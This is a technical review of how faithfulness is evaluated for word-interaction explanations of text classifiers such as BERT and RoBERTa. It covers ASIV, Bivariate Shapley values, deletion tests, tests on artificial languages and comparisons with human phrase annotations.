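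Random replacement words worked best on SST-2 with both classifiers. On Yelp, replacements from the language model trained on the reviews worked best for BERT, and those from the general language model worked best for RoBERTa. But 100 Yelp reviews are too few to detect small differences. If the drop varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.3, each Yelp average has a standard error of 0.03, and the four BERT scores, from 0.111 to 0.121, are indistinguishable. On the 1,000 SST-2 reviews, the standard error would be below 0.01, so chance can't explain ASIV's lead there.

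### Where the lead could come from

Direction is an unlikely explanation, since exact ASIV arrows are equal both ways. The two published matrices allow a small check. The total weight of the arrows into each word serves here as a simple stand-in for PageRank, and averaging the two arrows of each pair removes all direction:

| Review | Word | Total, arrows as published | Total, arrows averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
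| "you might not buy the ideas" | "not" (1st) | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| | "you" (2nd) | 0.192 | 0.169 |
| "a waste of good performances" | "waste" (1st) | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| | "good" (2nd) | 0.311 | 0.273 |

The same word ranks first in each review with or without direction, so a test that deletes one word would give the same result either way. Two reviews are too few to show whether direction matters, but repeating the full test with averaged arrows would show this without new estimates.

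In the first review, the Shapley interaction index ranks "you" first, with a total of 0.013, and gives "not" −0.091. Deleting "you" leaves "might not buy the ideas", which is presumably still negative.

Direction can't explain this contrast, but the weighting of contexts might. A test that deletes a fifth of the words keeps most of the text, which suits ASIV's emphasis on large contexts. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, found a similar effect in networks that match images with captions. Giving more weight to nearly complete inputs improved their explanations when they deleted up to half the input, and giving more weight to sparse inputs helped when they deleted more. If the weighting explains ASIV's lead, the advantage is real, but a symmetric index could share it.

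The choice of replacement words may matter even more. For RoBERTa on SST-2, ASIV scores 0.26 higher with random words than with padding, but with padding it leads HEDGE by only 0.04. Lu and colleagues do not say which replacement the rival methods used. They also do not say how they treated negative arrows, and that treatment could also have favoured ASIV.

The competing methods may also have scored unusually low. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports an AOPC of 0.441 for HEDGE on SST-2 when 20% of the words are deleted, between three and seven times HEDGE's scores in Lu and colleagues' table. A different classifier or sample of reviews could explain part of the gap. In the same test, leave-one-out scores 0.420 and LIME, which fits a weighted sum of single words to the classifier's outputs, scores 0.497. These simple methods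 did about as well as the best version of ASIV, though not in a direct comparison.

The most important omission is a comparison with plain Shapley values. A graph takes far more computation than a list of word scores, so it should at least find important words better than the list does. Lu and colleagues also report no scores for words deleted at random, so it is hard to know whether an AOPC of 0.02 is better than chance.

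### Masking the redundant words

Masoomi and colleagues used the redundancy graph to separate the inputs in each example that other inputs make redundant from the rest. They then masked one group at a time, in up to 500 test examples per dataset. The datasets cover film reviews, two image collections, gene activity and three tables of survey or census answers.

| Dataset | Redundant part: share masked | Labels kept | The rest: share masked | Labels kept |
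| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB reviews | 3.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| COPDGene (gene activity) | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
| Census | 23.8% | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Divorce survey | 22.2% | 100% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Drug survey | 43.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 48.5% |

They take the contrast as validation of directional redundancy. For the reviews, however, the difference in mask size is enough to explain it. Removing 3.5% of the words would rarely change a label, whichever words they were, and removing 96.5% leaves almost nothing to classify.

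The classifier probably kept 54% of its labels because it gives every nearly blank review the same label. When Masoomi and colleagues estimated the arrows by regression, the second mask covered only 76.3% of the words, yet the share of labels kept was again exactly 54.0%. In each of the other four datasets with two classes, the share kept was also the same under both estimates. A fixed default label would produce this pattern, because the share kept would depend only on how many examples had that label before masking.

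MNIST is the exception, since the smaller mask did the damage. Masking here means painting part of the image black, and the background of these digits is already black, so much of the larger mask probably changed nothing. A fairer test for text would compare deleting the redundant words with deleting the same number of random words, and with deleting the same number of words with the lowest Shapley values.

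### A tie with the ordinary Shapley value

For their main ranking, Masoomi and colleagues applied PageRank to the weighted graph and drew insertion and deletion curves. These are the average heights for the IMDB reviews:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bivariate Shapley value, sampling | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value, sampling | 0.45 | 0.02 |
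| Bivariate Shapley value, regression | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value, regression | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.32 | 0.29 |

On all seven datasets, the two sampled methods have the same scores to two decimals on both measures. The graph was therefore no better at identifying influential words than a list of Shapley values that took half as long to compute. With regression, the graph did better than the list, but it also used twice as many samples.

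A second test removed the lowest-ranked inputs. With half the words removed, the classifier kept its original label for 100% of IMDB reviews under both sampled methods, compared with 64.4% under the Shapley interaction index. The two sampled methods differed only on CIFAR10, where they scored 93.0% and 92.4%, a difference within the reported error. On these measures, Masoomi and colleagues' method matches the best single-word explanations, although they describe it as superior to them.

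The tie is no surprise, because PageRank on these graphs comes close to a single-word ranking.

### Groups of interchangeable words

Another experiment by Masoomi and colleagues tested relations between pairs of words. They took groups of mutually redundant words, which are joined by near-zero arrows, and masked random words in each group until only one remained. The classifier's labels hardly changed. Masking changed many more labels when they formed the groups from the symmetric indices instead, and they concluded that direction is critical for finding interchangeable words.

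The comparison is unfair to the symmetric indices because a near-zero mixed difference suggests that two words are independent, while a near-zero bivariate arrow suggests redundancy. In the additive classifier whose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all interactions are zero. The grouping rule would therefore treat the words as interchangeable, and keeping a random one could leave just 0.1 of the score. Redundant words usually have a clearly negative interaction when both support the label, so a fair comparison would have tested the symmetric indices for negative values instead.

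A group can also pass the test because none of its words matter. If neither "the" nor "movie" affects the classifier, the arrows between them are near zero and masking one of them is harmless. The test would be more convincing if it also masked the last member of the group. In the earlier review "dull, awful, terrible", v stays at 0.4 when either "awful" or "terrible" is masked and falls to 0.2 when both are. That fall would show that the two words share a real influence. Without this extra step, the experiment supports the claim that the masked words were dispensable, but not that the words in a group could replace one another.

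### Nodes and arrows

The main objection to most of these tests is that they evaluate only how a graph ranks its words. The graph of a 20-word review has 380 arrows, and the ranking reduces them to an order of 20 words, so very different graphs can give the same ranking.

PageRank can rank words correctly even when they don't interact, as it did for the additive classifier. A high AOPC therefore can't show that the arrow not→funny has the right weight, or that its weight should differ from that of funny→not.

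A test of arrows has to compare deletions within a pair. For an interaction such as ASIV, one would run the classifier on the full text, without word i, without word j, and without both. In "this film is not funny", the pair "not" and "funny" gives 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7, and "this" and "film" give 0. Over many pairs, the arrows should predict the size and sign of these results. The test would be more independent if it replaced deleted words differently from the method that built the graph. It still could not confirm an arrow's direction, because the four runs give a single number per pair.

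The direction of the bivariate arrows gives a testable prediction. If the arrow worst→surprisingly is missing and the reverse arrow is heavy, deleting "surprisingly" should lower the classifier's score less than deleting "worst". The two words' Shapley values usually give the same prediction, so the test is informative only for pairs where the arrows and the Shapley values disagree. If the arrows were right about most of those pairs, that would show that they add information beyond the Shapley values.

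### Tests that delete pairs

Some researchers have begun to delete pairs, though mostly outside text classification. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) takes the top 10% of single features in each type of input, such as image and text, and forms pairs across the types. On all three datasets, masking the pairs with the highest interaction scores hurt performance more than masking random pairs from the same pool. Drawing both sets from one pool keeps single-feature importance roughly equal, but the top pairs may still contain the strongest features in the pool. The drop in performance also includes each feature's separate effect. Subtracting the drops caused by masking each feature alone would isolate the interaction.

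For text, Sun and colleagues mask the same number of tokens for pairs as for single words, because a pair would otherwise have the advantage of covering two words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes masking one more pair at each step.

The 2025 study of image–caption networks extends insertion and deletion curves to pairs of tokens. An explanation gives each token a score and each pair an interaction, and the sum of these over any selection of tokens predicts the network's output for that selection. For each selection size, the researchers look for the selections with the highest and lowest predictions and run the network on both. They score the explanation by adding up the gaps between the two outputs across all sizes.

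In an invented review, "bad, awful, slow", the words "bad" and "awful" are worth 0.4 each alone and still 0.4 together, while "slow" always adds 0.2. All three words have a Shapley value of 0.2, so ranking them by that value doesn't show which two to keep. The pair scores correctly predict 0.6 for "bad, slow" but only 0.4 for "bad, awful".

Baniecki and colleagues averaged the curves over 1,000 inputs, and their interaction method beat the single-token methods. Modelling pairs was not enough, since a rival method that scored only pairs of one word and one image patch, without single-token effects, did poorly. These curves can't test direction. A selection either contains both members of a pair or it doesn't, so a directed graph would have to merge the two arrows between each pair into one number before making a prediction.

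### Texts unlike the training data

All deletion tests also share the problem that removing words produces texts unlike any the classifier saw in training. A drop in its score may therefore reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the words. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method called ROAR, which tries to separate the two effects by retraining the model on inputs with the content removed. But the retrained model may use words that the original ignored, so its results are weak evidence about the original classifier. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps instead, because the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the class.

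Another reply is to remove words only partly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out some of the numbers that represent each token. In soft comprehensiveness, a word with an importance score of 0.8 loses each of its numbers with a probability of 0.8. *Noiser* (2025) uses the soft measures, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023, to evaluate explanations of language models. The soft measures use the full range of scores, whereas ordinary deletion treats all the selected words alike. But a partly erased word is hardly natural input either, and the soft measures still need one score per word.

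Deletion tests are a reasonable check on Bivariate Shapley values and ASIV, because both are defined by what happens when words are missing. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which concerns explanations in terms of concepts, calls such tests unreliable and leaves them out, but leaving them out goes too far for word graphs. The tests can't, however, establish how the classifier treats ordinary reviews. Whether the altered texts make sense to people is a separate matter, since faithfulness concerns only the classifier.

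The choice of replacement still affects the result. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, used two kinds of perturbation for this reason. A possible example in Lu and colleagues' table is BERT on Yelp, where the padding version of ASIV has the lowest AOPC of the four versions but the best log-odds. The log-odds test also replaces words with padding, and an explanation may do well partly because it removes words in the same way as the test.

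### What the best possible ranking would score

AOPC also depends on the classifier, even when the ranking is perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) searched every deletion order for short Yelp reviews, averaging the drop over every step. The highest score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Lu and colleagues' scores of 0.43 for RoBERTa and 0.19 for BERT therefore don't show that ASIV explains RoBERTa better than BERT.

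The correction rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Checking every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues also use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The search took about a minute for BERT on a 100-word text, using a high-end graphics processor. Across twelve classifiers, normalization often changed which classifier seemed best explained, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods for a given classifier. Normalization would probably not change ASIV's lead, although Lu and colleagues measured the drop at only one level.

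The limits differ partly because of interactions. Edin and colleagues compare two artificial classifiers with four inputs in two pairs, which contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to the output. In the first, the members of a pair are redundant, so either one is enough to contribute the pair's full value. Deleting inputs in the best order gives total drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1 after each deletion, an average of 0.6. In the second, both members are necessary, and the best order gives 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.925. Redundancy lowers the score of even a perfect ranking because deleting the first of two redundant words doesn't change the output.

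## Tests against known rules and human judgement

Deletion tests can compare two graphs of the same decision, but they don't show what the correct graph would look like. To check a graph against an outside standard, researchers can train a classifier on a rule they wrote, so that they know which symbols interact, or ask people which phrases in a text belong together. So far, such tests have mainly checked which words a method connects, rather than the direction of the arrows.

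### Artificial languages

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones. In their simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical, as in "aabcb" but not "cabcb". The networks labelled every training and test string correctly. They could hardly have done so without learning the rule, so only the first two symbols should interact.

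To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema take each symbol in a true pair and rank its partner among the other symbols by the strength of the interaction. The average rank is 1 if the true partner always comes first, 0 if it always comes last, and about 0.5 for random scores. One of the methods they tested, group ablation, simply measures how much the output changes when both symbols are removed. These are the results for three kinds of replacement symbol:

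| Method | From well-formed strings | From corrupted strings | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A short calculation shows why the two Shapley indices succeed when removed symbols are replaced with sampled ones. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, and the language's three symbols are equally common. If only one of the first two symbols remains, its new neighbour matches it a third of the time, so the average output is 1/3. If neither remains, replacements from a well-formed string match each other, so the output is 1 and the mixed difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Replacements from a corrupted string don't match, so the output is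 0 and the difference is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 1/3. The difference is positive in both cases, and it is zero for every other pair. If zeros replace the symbols instead, the input is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the rule doesn't determine what the output should be.

Two harder languages gave similar results. One consists of nested round and square brackets, where the true pairs are the matching brackets. The other consists of palindromes, where each symbol in the first half is paired with its counterpart in the second.

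### From artificial languages to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. As the standard they used a parser's grammatical tree, in which each word except the root has a parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, the parent of the first "the" is "sugar". The table compares zeros with replacements that the researchers sampled together, without regard to the remaining symbols or words:

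| Method | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: sampled | Palindromes: zeros | Palindromes: sampled | English: zeros | English: sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Sampling was much better than zeros in both artificial languages but worse in English, so the bracket results were a poor guide to which replacement to use with RoBERTa. Success in a small, controlled setting may not carry over to natural language, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem.

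The English results are harder to interpret because nobody knows whether RoBERTa uses the parser's tree. A low rank could mean that the method failed or that the network used something else, and Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge both possibilities. The ranks also fell as sentences got longer, and they correlated only weakly (0.14) with the network's predictions of acceptability.

The bracket language also provides evidence on whether replacements should fit the remaining text. Using replacements that fit raised the Shapley interaction index's score from 0.92 to 0.99. Replacing each bracket with its counterpart of the other type gave a perfect score, but English words have no such counterparts.

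The paper's conclusion that Archipelago and integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the correct interactions is a little too strong, since each scored 1.00 on the simplest language with one of the replacements. On brackets, their best scores were 0.55 and 0.84, respectively.

### How to plant a direction

All the methods in these experiments are symmetric, and so are the rules. An opening bracket requires its closing bracket, and vice versa. The scoring procedure could handle a directed graph, because it ranks partners separately for each symbol, but testing one would require a language with a one-way relation.

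One candidate is a language in which a string is valid if it contains "a", or if it contains both "b" and "c". In a string with one of each, "b" adds nothing once "a" is present, whereas "a" can still matter when "b" is present. With v = 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, the exact values are:

| Arrow | Bivariate Shapley value | ASIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a→b, a→c | 0 | −1/3 |
| b→a, c→a | 1/6 | −1/3 |
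| b→c, c→b | 1/6 | 1/6 |

An estimated graph of bivariate Shapley values should therefore have no arrows out of "a". Such an arrow would mean that the network had not learned the rule, or that the replacements or the sampling had introduced an error. A filler symbol that appears throughout the training strings but never affects validity would be a safe replacement. ASIV would correctly show an interaction between "a" and "b", but any difference between the two arrows connecting them would be an error.

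The experiment would also need a control, such as a network trained to add a fixed amount for each symbol, because the bivariate graph has arrows even when the symbols don't interact.

The researcher would have to derive the right answer from the definition of the arrow, because intuition about grammar can mislead. Suppose "n" reverses the symbol "s" that follows it, so that v is 0 for "n", 1 for "s" and −1 for both. The bivariate Shapley value is −0.5 for n→s and −1 for s→n, because adding "n" to "s" changes the score more than adding "s" to "n". Grammar might suggest a heavy arrow n→s instead, since "n" acts on "s". Both ASIV arrows are −1.

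A related idea works for large language models. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July 2026, includes a study that gives a model passages with conflicting answers to a question. If one passage supports "Philadelphia" and the other "Cleveland", an answer of "Cleveland" indicates which passage the model used, and a good explanation should highlight that passage. In tests with five models and four datasets, widely used techniques such as gradient-based ones did this poorly. The passage's position biased all the techniques, and the length of the context also affected them. The study scored single words, but it shows that one can know what an explanation should highlight without training a toy network.

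### Phrases that people connect

The second standard is human judgement. Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx, a collection of 7,071 text pairs in which people marked the phrases that belong together. Of these, 3,865 come from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 3,206 come from FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence from Wikipedia.

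Three trained annotators worked on each pair. They linked a phrase in one text to a phrase in the other and labelled the relation:

- a synonym, such as "two young children" and "two kids"
- an antonym, such as "two men" and "two women"
- a hypernym, where one phrase is more general, such as "dinner" and "French dinner"

Annotators first marked the longest suitable phrases, then shorter phrases inside them if those had a relation of their own. The researchers automatically added exact matches and phrases that had no partner in the other text.

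Annotators often disagreed about where a phrase began and ended. The table shows the share of marked connections that all three annotators found, calculated from the published counts:

| Requirement | SNLI, short phrases | SNLI, long phrases | FEVER, short phrases | FEVER, long phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same words exactly | 11% | 24% | 15% | 33% |
| At least one word in common in each phrase | 20% | 65% | 33% | 68% |

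When all three annotators had marked exactly the same phrases, they agreed well on the type of relation, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.71 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they also saw the correct label, and the rules for marking relations depended on it, which must have made agreement on the type easier. For example, they could mark antonyms only in contradictions, and had to mark at least one in each.

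Hypernyms are a poor test of directed word graphs. They have a direction based on meaning, since "dinner" is more general than "French dinner", but there is no reason for a classifier's arrows to match it, because the arrows describe what each phrase adds to a score.

### Do classifiers use the same connections?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of BERT and RoBERTa and tested whether the models' predictions depended on the annotated phrases. They deleted both phrases in a connected pair, or kept only those phrases, and adjusted the results for the number of words involved. For each label, they checked whether the relation that should decide it, such as an antonym for a contradiction, had the largest effect of any relation.

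It did in 23 of 36 comparisons, or 64%. A random order of the relations would give about 30%, because some labels have two relevant relations and only a few others. The classifiers also depended more on connections that more annotators had marked. Both results suggest that the classifiers rely partly on the same phrases as people do.

The tests against human annotations are weaker evidence about interactions, because deleting "two men" and "two women" together removes each phrase's separate effect and any joint effect. One comparison partly addresses this by pairing one annotated phrase with a random one. For short phrases, the annotated pairs had a larger effect than these half-random pairs for every label except entailment in SNLI. For long phrases in FEVER, the random pairs mostly had larger effects, perhaps because the annotated phrases contained many unnecessary words.

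The researchers also tried the reverse, extracting phrase pairs from a classifier's attention weights. Keeping only the top three pairs preserved the classifier's accuracy much better than keeping random phrases. Yet deleting the top three had less effect than deleting random phrases. The extracted pairs were often enough to support the decision, but other words could support it too.

### Words, word pairs and phrase pairs compared

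Sun and colleagues used these annotations in the broadest comparison of the three forms of explanation (single words, word pairs and phrase pairs). They fine-tuned BERT and BART (a network that combines a reading part with a writing part) on SNLI and FEVER. For each form, they used three techniques, based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. The Shapley technique for word pairs was the bivariate Shapley value.

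The comparison does not test direction, because the researchers average the scores of the two arrows between each pair of words. In "not funny", scores of 0.15 and 0.40 would become 0.275. The researchers also keep only pairs with one word from each text.

The comparison measures four properties, and all three forms highlight about the same number of words.

Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only those words, and checking whether the predicted label changed. Each test covered 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two classifiers, two datasets and three techniques. When they deleted the highlighted words, single words did best in seven comparisons and word pairs in five. When they kept only the highlighted words, phrase pairs did best in seven and single words in three.

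**Agreement with people.** This is the average precision with which a ranking recovers the annotated connections, where 100 is perfect. These are the results based on Shapley values:

| Classifier and dataset | Word pairs | Random word pairs | Phrase pairs | Random phrase pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SNLI | 29.0 | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| BERT, FEVER | 4.0 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| BART, SNLI | 32.4 | 13.8 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
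| BART, FEVER | 4.7 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 16.8 |

On FEVER, the word pairs from the bivariate Shapley value matched the annotations less often than random pairs did. Phrase pairs from attention weights reached 57.4 for BERT on SNLI, the best result in the study.

Simulatability measures how much the highlighted words help a second network, the simulator, predict the classifier's labels. The simulator learns from texts with those words marked. The score is its gain in F1, in percentage points, over a simulator given the same texts without marks.

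**Complexity** is the entropy of the highest importance scores, and a lower value means a simpler explanation. For example, two equal scores have an entropy of 0.69, while a 90-to-10 split has an entropy of 0.33.

The last two properties gave these results for the Shapley-based explanations:

| Classifier and dataset | Gain: words | Gain: word pairs | Gain: phrase pairs | Complexity: words | Complexity: word pairs | Complexity: phrase pairs |
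| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SNLI | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| BERT, FEVER | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| BART, SNLI | 8.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| BART, FEVER | 6.7 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 2.82 | 3.30 | 2.73 |

Word pairs helped the simulator least in all four rows, whether the researchers marked the highlighted words inside the text or listed them after it. Word pairs were also the most complex form, except for BERT on SNLI, where they were the simplest.

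Sun and colleagues conclude that phrase pairs do best overall, and the results across all three techniques mostly support that conclusion. The thesis reprints the study without changing its scientific content.

The leakage of single-word effects could explain why the bivariate pairs did so poorly. Suppose a classifier only adds up fixed effects, and one word in the claim is worth 0.8 while twenty words in the evidence are worth 0.01 each. The average of the two arrows between the strong word and any of the others is (0.4 + 0.005)/2, or about 0.2. Twenty pairs tie for first place, all containing the strong word, and the choice of its partner is arbitrary. Such a ranking would have high complexity and would rarely match the annotations. Sun and colleagues do not report how often one word dominated the top pairs, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

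### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

The annotators saw only a text and its correct label, not the classifiers, and they marked the connections that justify the label. A classifier can reach the same label using different evidence. If it has learned to label any sentence with "nobody" a contradiction, a faithful explanation will highlight "nobody". The annotators would have linked "running" in one sentence to "sleeping" in the other, so the faithful explanation would score badly, while one that falsely showed that link would score well.

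A low score, such as the 4.0 for BERT on FEVER, could therefore mean either that the bivariate Shapley value describes the classifier poorly or that it correctly shows the classifier using connections that people would not. In the deletion tests by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, the classifiers did depend on many of the annotated phrases. This makes the second reading less likely but doesn't rule it out for individual texts.

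Sun and colleagues found that phrase pairs best matched people's judgements about which phrases belong together, but never ranked first in tests that deleted the highlighted words. They suggest that whole phrases make sense to people partly because the phrases include words that the classifier doesn't need.

### What a simulator can show

A simulator's gain shows that the marks carry information about the classifier's label. Sun and colleagues use the simulator as a cheap substitute for people, citing earlier work in which such gains correlated with human evaluations.

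But the simulator also sees the marks at test time, and it can learn to use them as a code. If a method marked the first word whenever the label was a contradiction and the last word otherwise, a simulator would quickly learn to separate contradictions from the other labels, although the marks would explain nothing. Sun and colleagues argue that leakage isn't a concern because the marks add no text beyond the input, but the position of a mark can still depend on the predicted label.

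The simulator is also a network of the same type as the classifier, and it learns from many marked examples, while a person who opens a graph for the first time has no such training. The best way to insert the explanations differed between networks, with BERT generally learning more from words listed after the text and BART from marks inside it. There is no reason to expect either result to carry over to people.

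Most importantly for directed graphs, the simulator never receives a graph. It gets the words of the top phrase pair, or a similar number of words from the other forms, with rank numbers but without arrows or weights, so a gain can't show whether anyone would read the arrow not→funny correctly.

### Studies with human readers

The thesis includes an experiment in which participants decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim. They saw the verdict and how certain the system was. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the uncertainty, and everyone could open two passages of evidence. The evidence mattered most, as 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none. Participants found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. Some used the evidence to catch explanations that were persuasive but wrong.

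That last result is a reason to worry about judging explanations by how convincing they look. To check a directed word graph against separate evidence, the reader has to delete words and run the classifier again.

None of these studies showed readers a directed word graph. Sun and colleagues propose displaying highlighted words and interactions to find out what people prefer, but leave this to future work. Preference would be a weak test, and a better one would ask readers to predict what happens to the classifier's label when a given word is removed. One group could see the graph, a second the same graph without arrowheads, and a third a plain list of Shapley values. Comparing the first group's predictions with the second's would test whether the arrowheads help, and comparing them with the third's would test whether the graph helps more than the list.

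### Writing explanations from a graph

Word interactions can also be useful without anyone looking at them. Yuan and colleagues feed them to a language model that answers a question and explains its answer in a sentence or two. Such explanations often sound sensible but leave out what determined the answer.

Their system first trains a model to predict only the label. It uses this model's attention weights to find important words, word pairs or phrase pairs, and keeps the top 30% of the words or word pairs. It turns the selection into a graph, and an extra layer in the writing model passes information along the graph's links. The researchers then train the writing model to produce the label and explanation together. They use BART and T5, which are the same kind of network.

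The faithfulness test inserts a random adjective before a noun, in up to 16 versions of each text. If an insertion changes the model's answer, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. The table shows the percentage of all texts for which at least one explanation omitted such a word. In e-SNLI, the model must explain its labels for SNLI sentence pairs. In ComVE, it must say which of two statements goes against common sense.

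| Source of the graph | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no graph | 17.7 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| single words | 11.1 | 14.8 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| word pairs | 11.0 | 15.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| phrase pairs | 10.1 | 14.6 | 76.4 | 63.8 |

The largest improvement, 12.2 percentage points for BART on ComVE, came from single words. On e-SNLI, the three kinds of graph differed by about one point, which is within the variation between training runs. On ComVE, T5 did worse with word pairs than with no graph. Yuan and colleagues point out that the first part of every ComVE text is the same question, so links between the question and the statements carry little information.

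T5's increase came from inserted words changing its answer more often. Among the texts whose answer changed, the share with an unfaithful explanation fell from 92.4% without a graph to 87.5% with word pairs, so the explanations became slightly better at mentioning the inserted word. Dividing the percentage for all texts by this share shows that the answer changed for about 75% of texts without a graph and 88% with word pairs.

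The test is also flawed because an explanation that repeated the whole text would always pass. It can also fail to distinguish between the methods. On a third dataset, which contained multiple-choice questions, BART's explanations were unfaithful for every text, with or without a graph.

Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations from each of several versions of T5 on a scale from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, explanations guided by word pairs scored 5.95 for avoiding redundant content, compared with 5.86 for those written without a graph.
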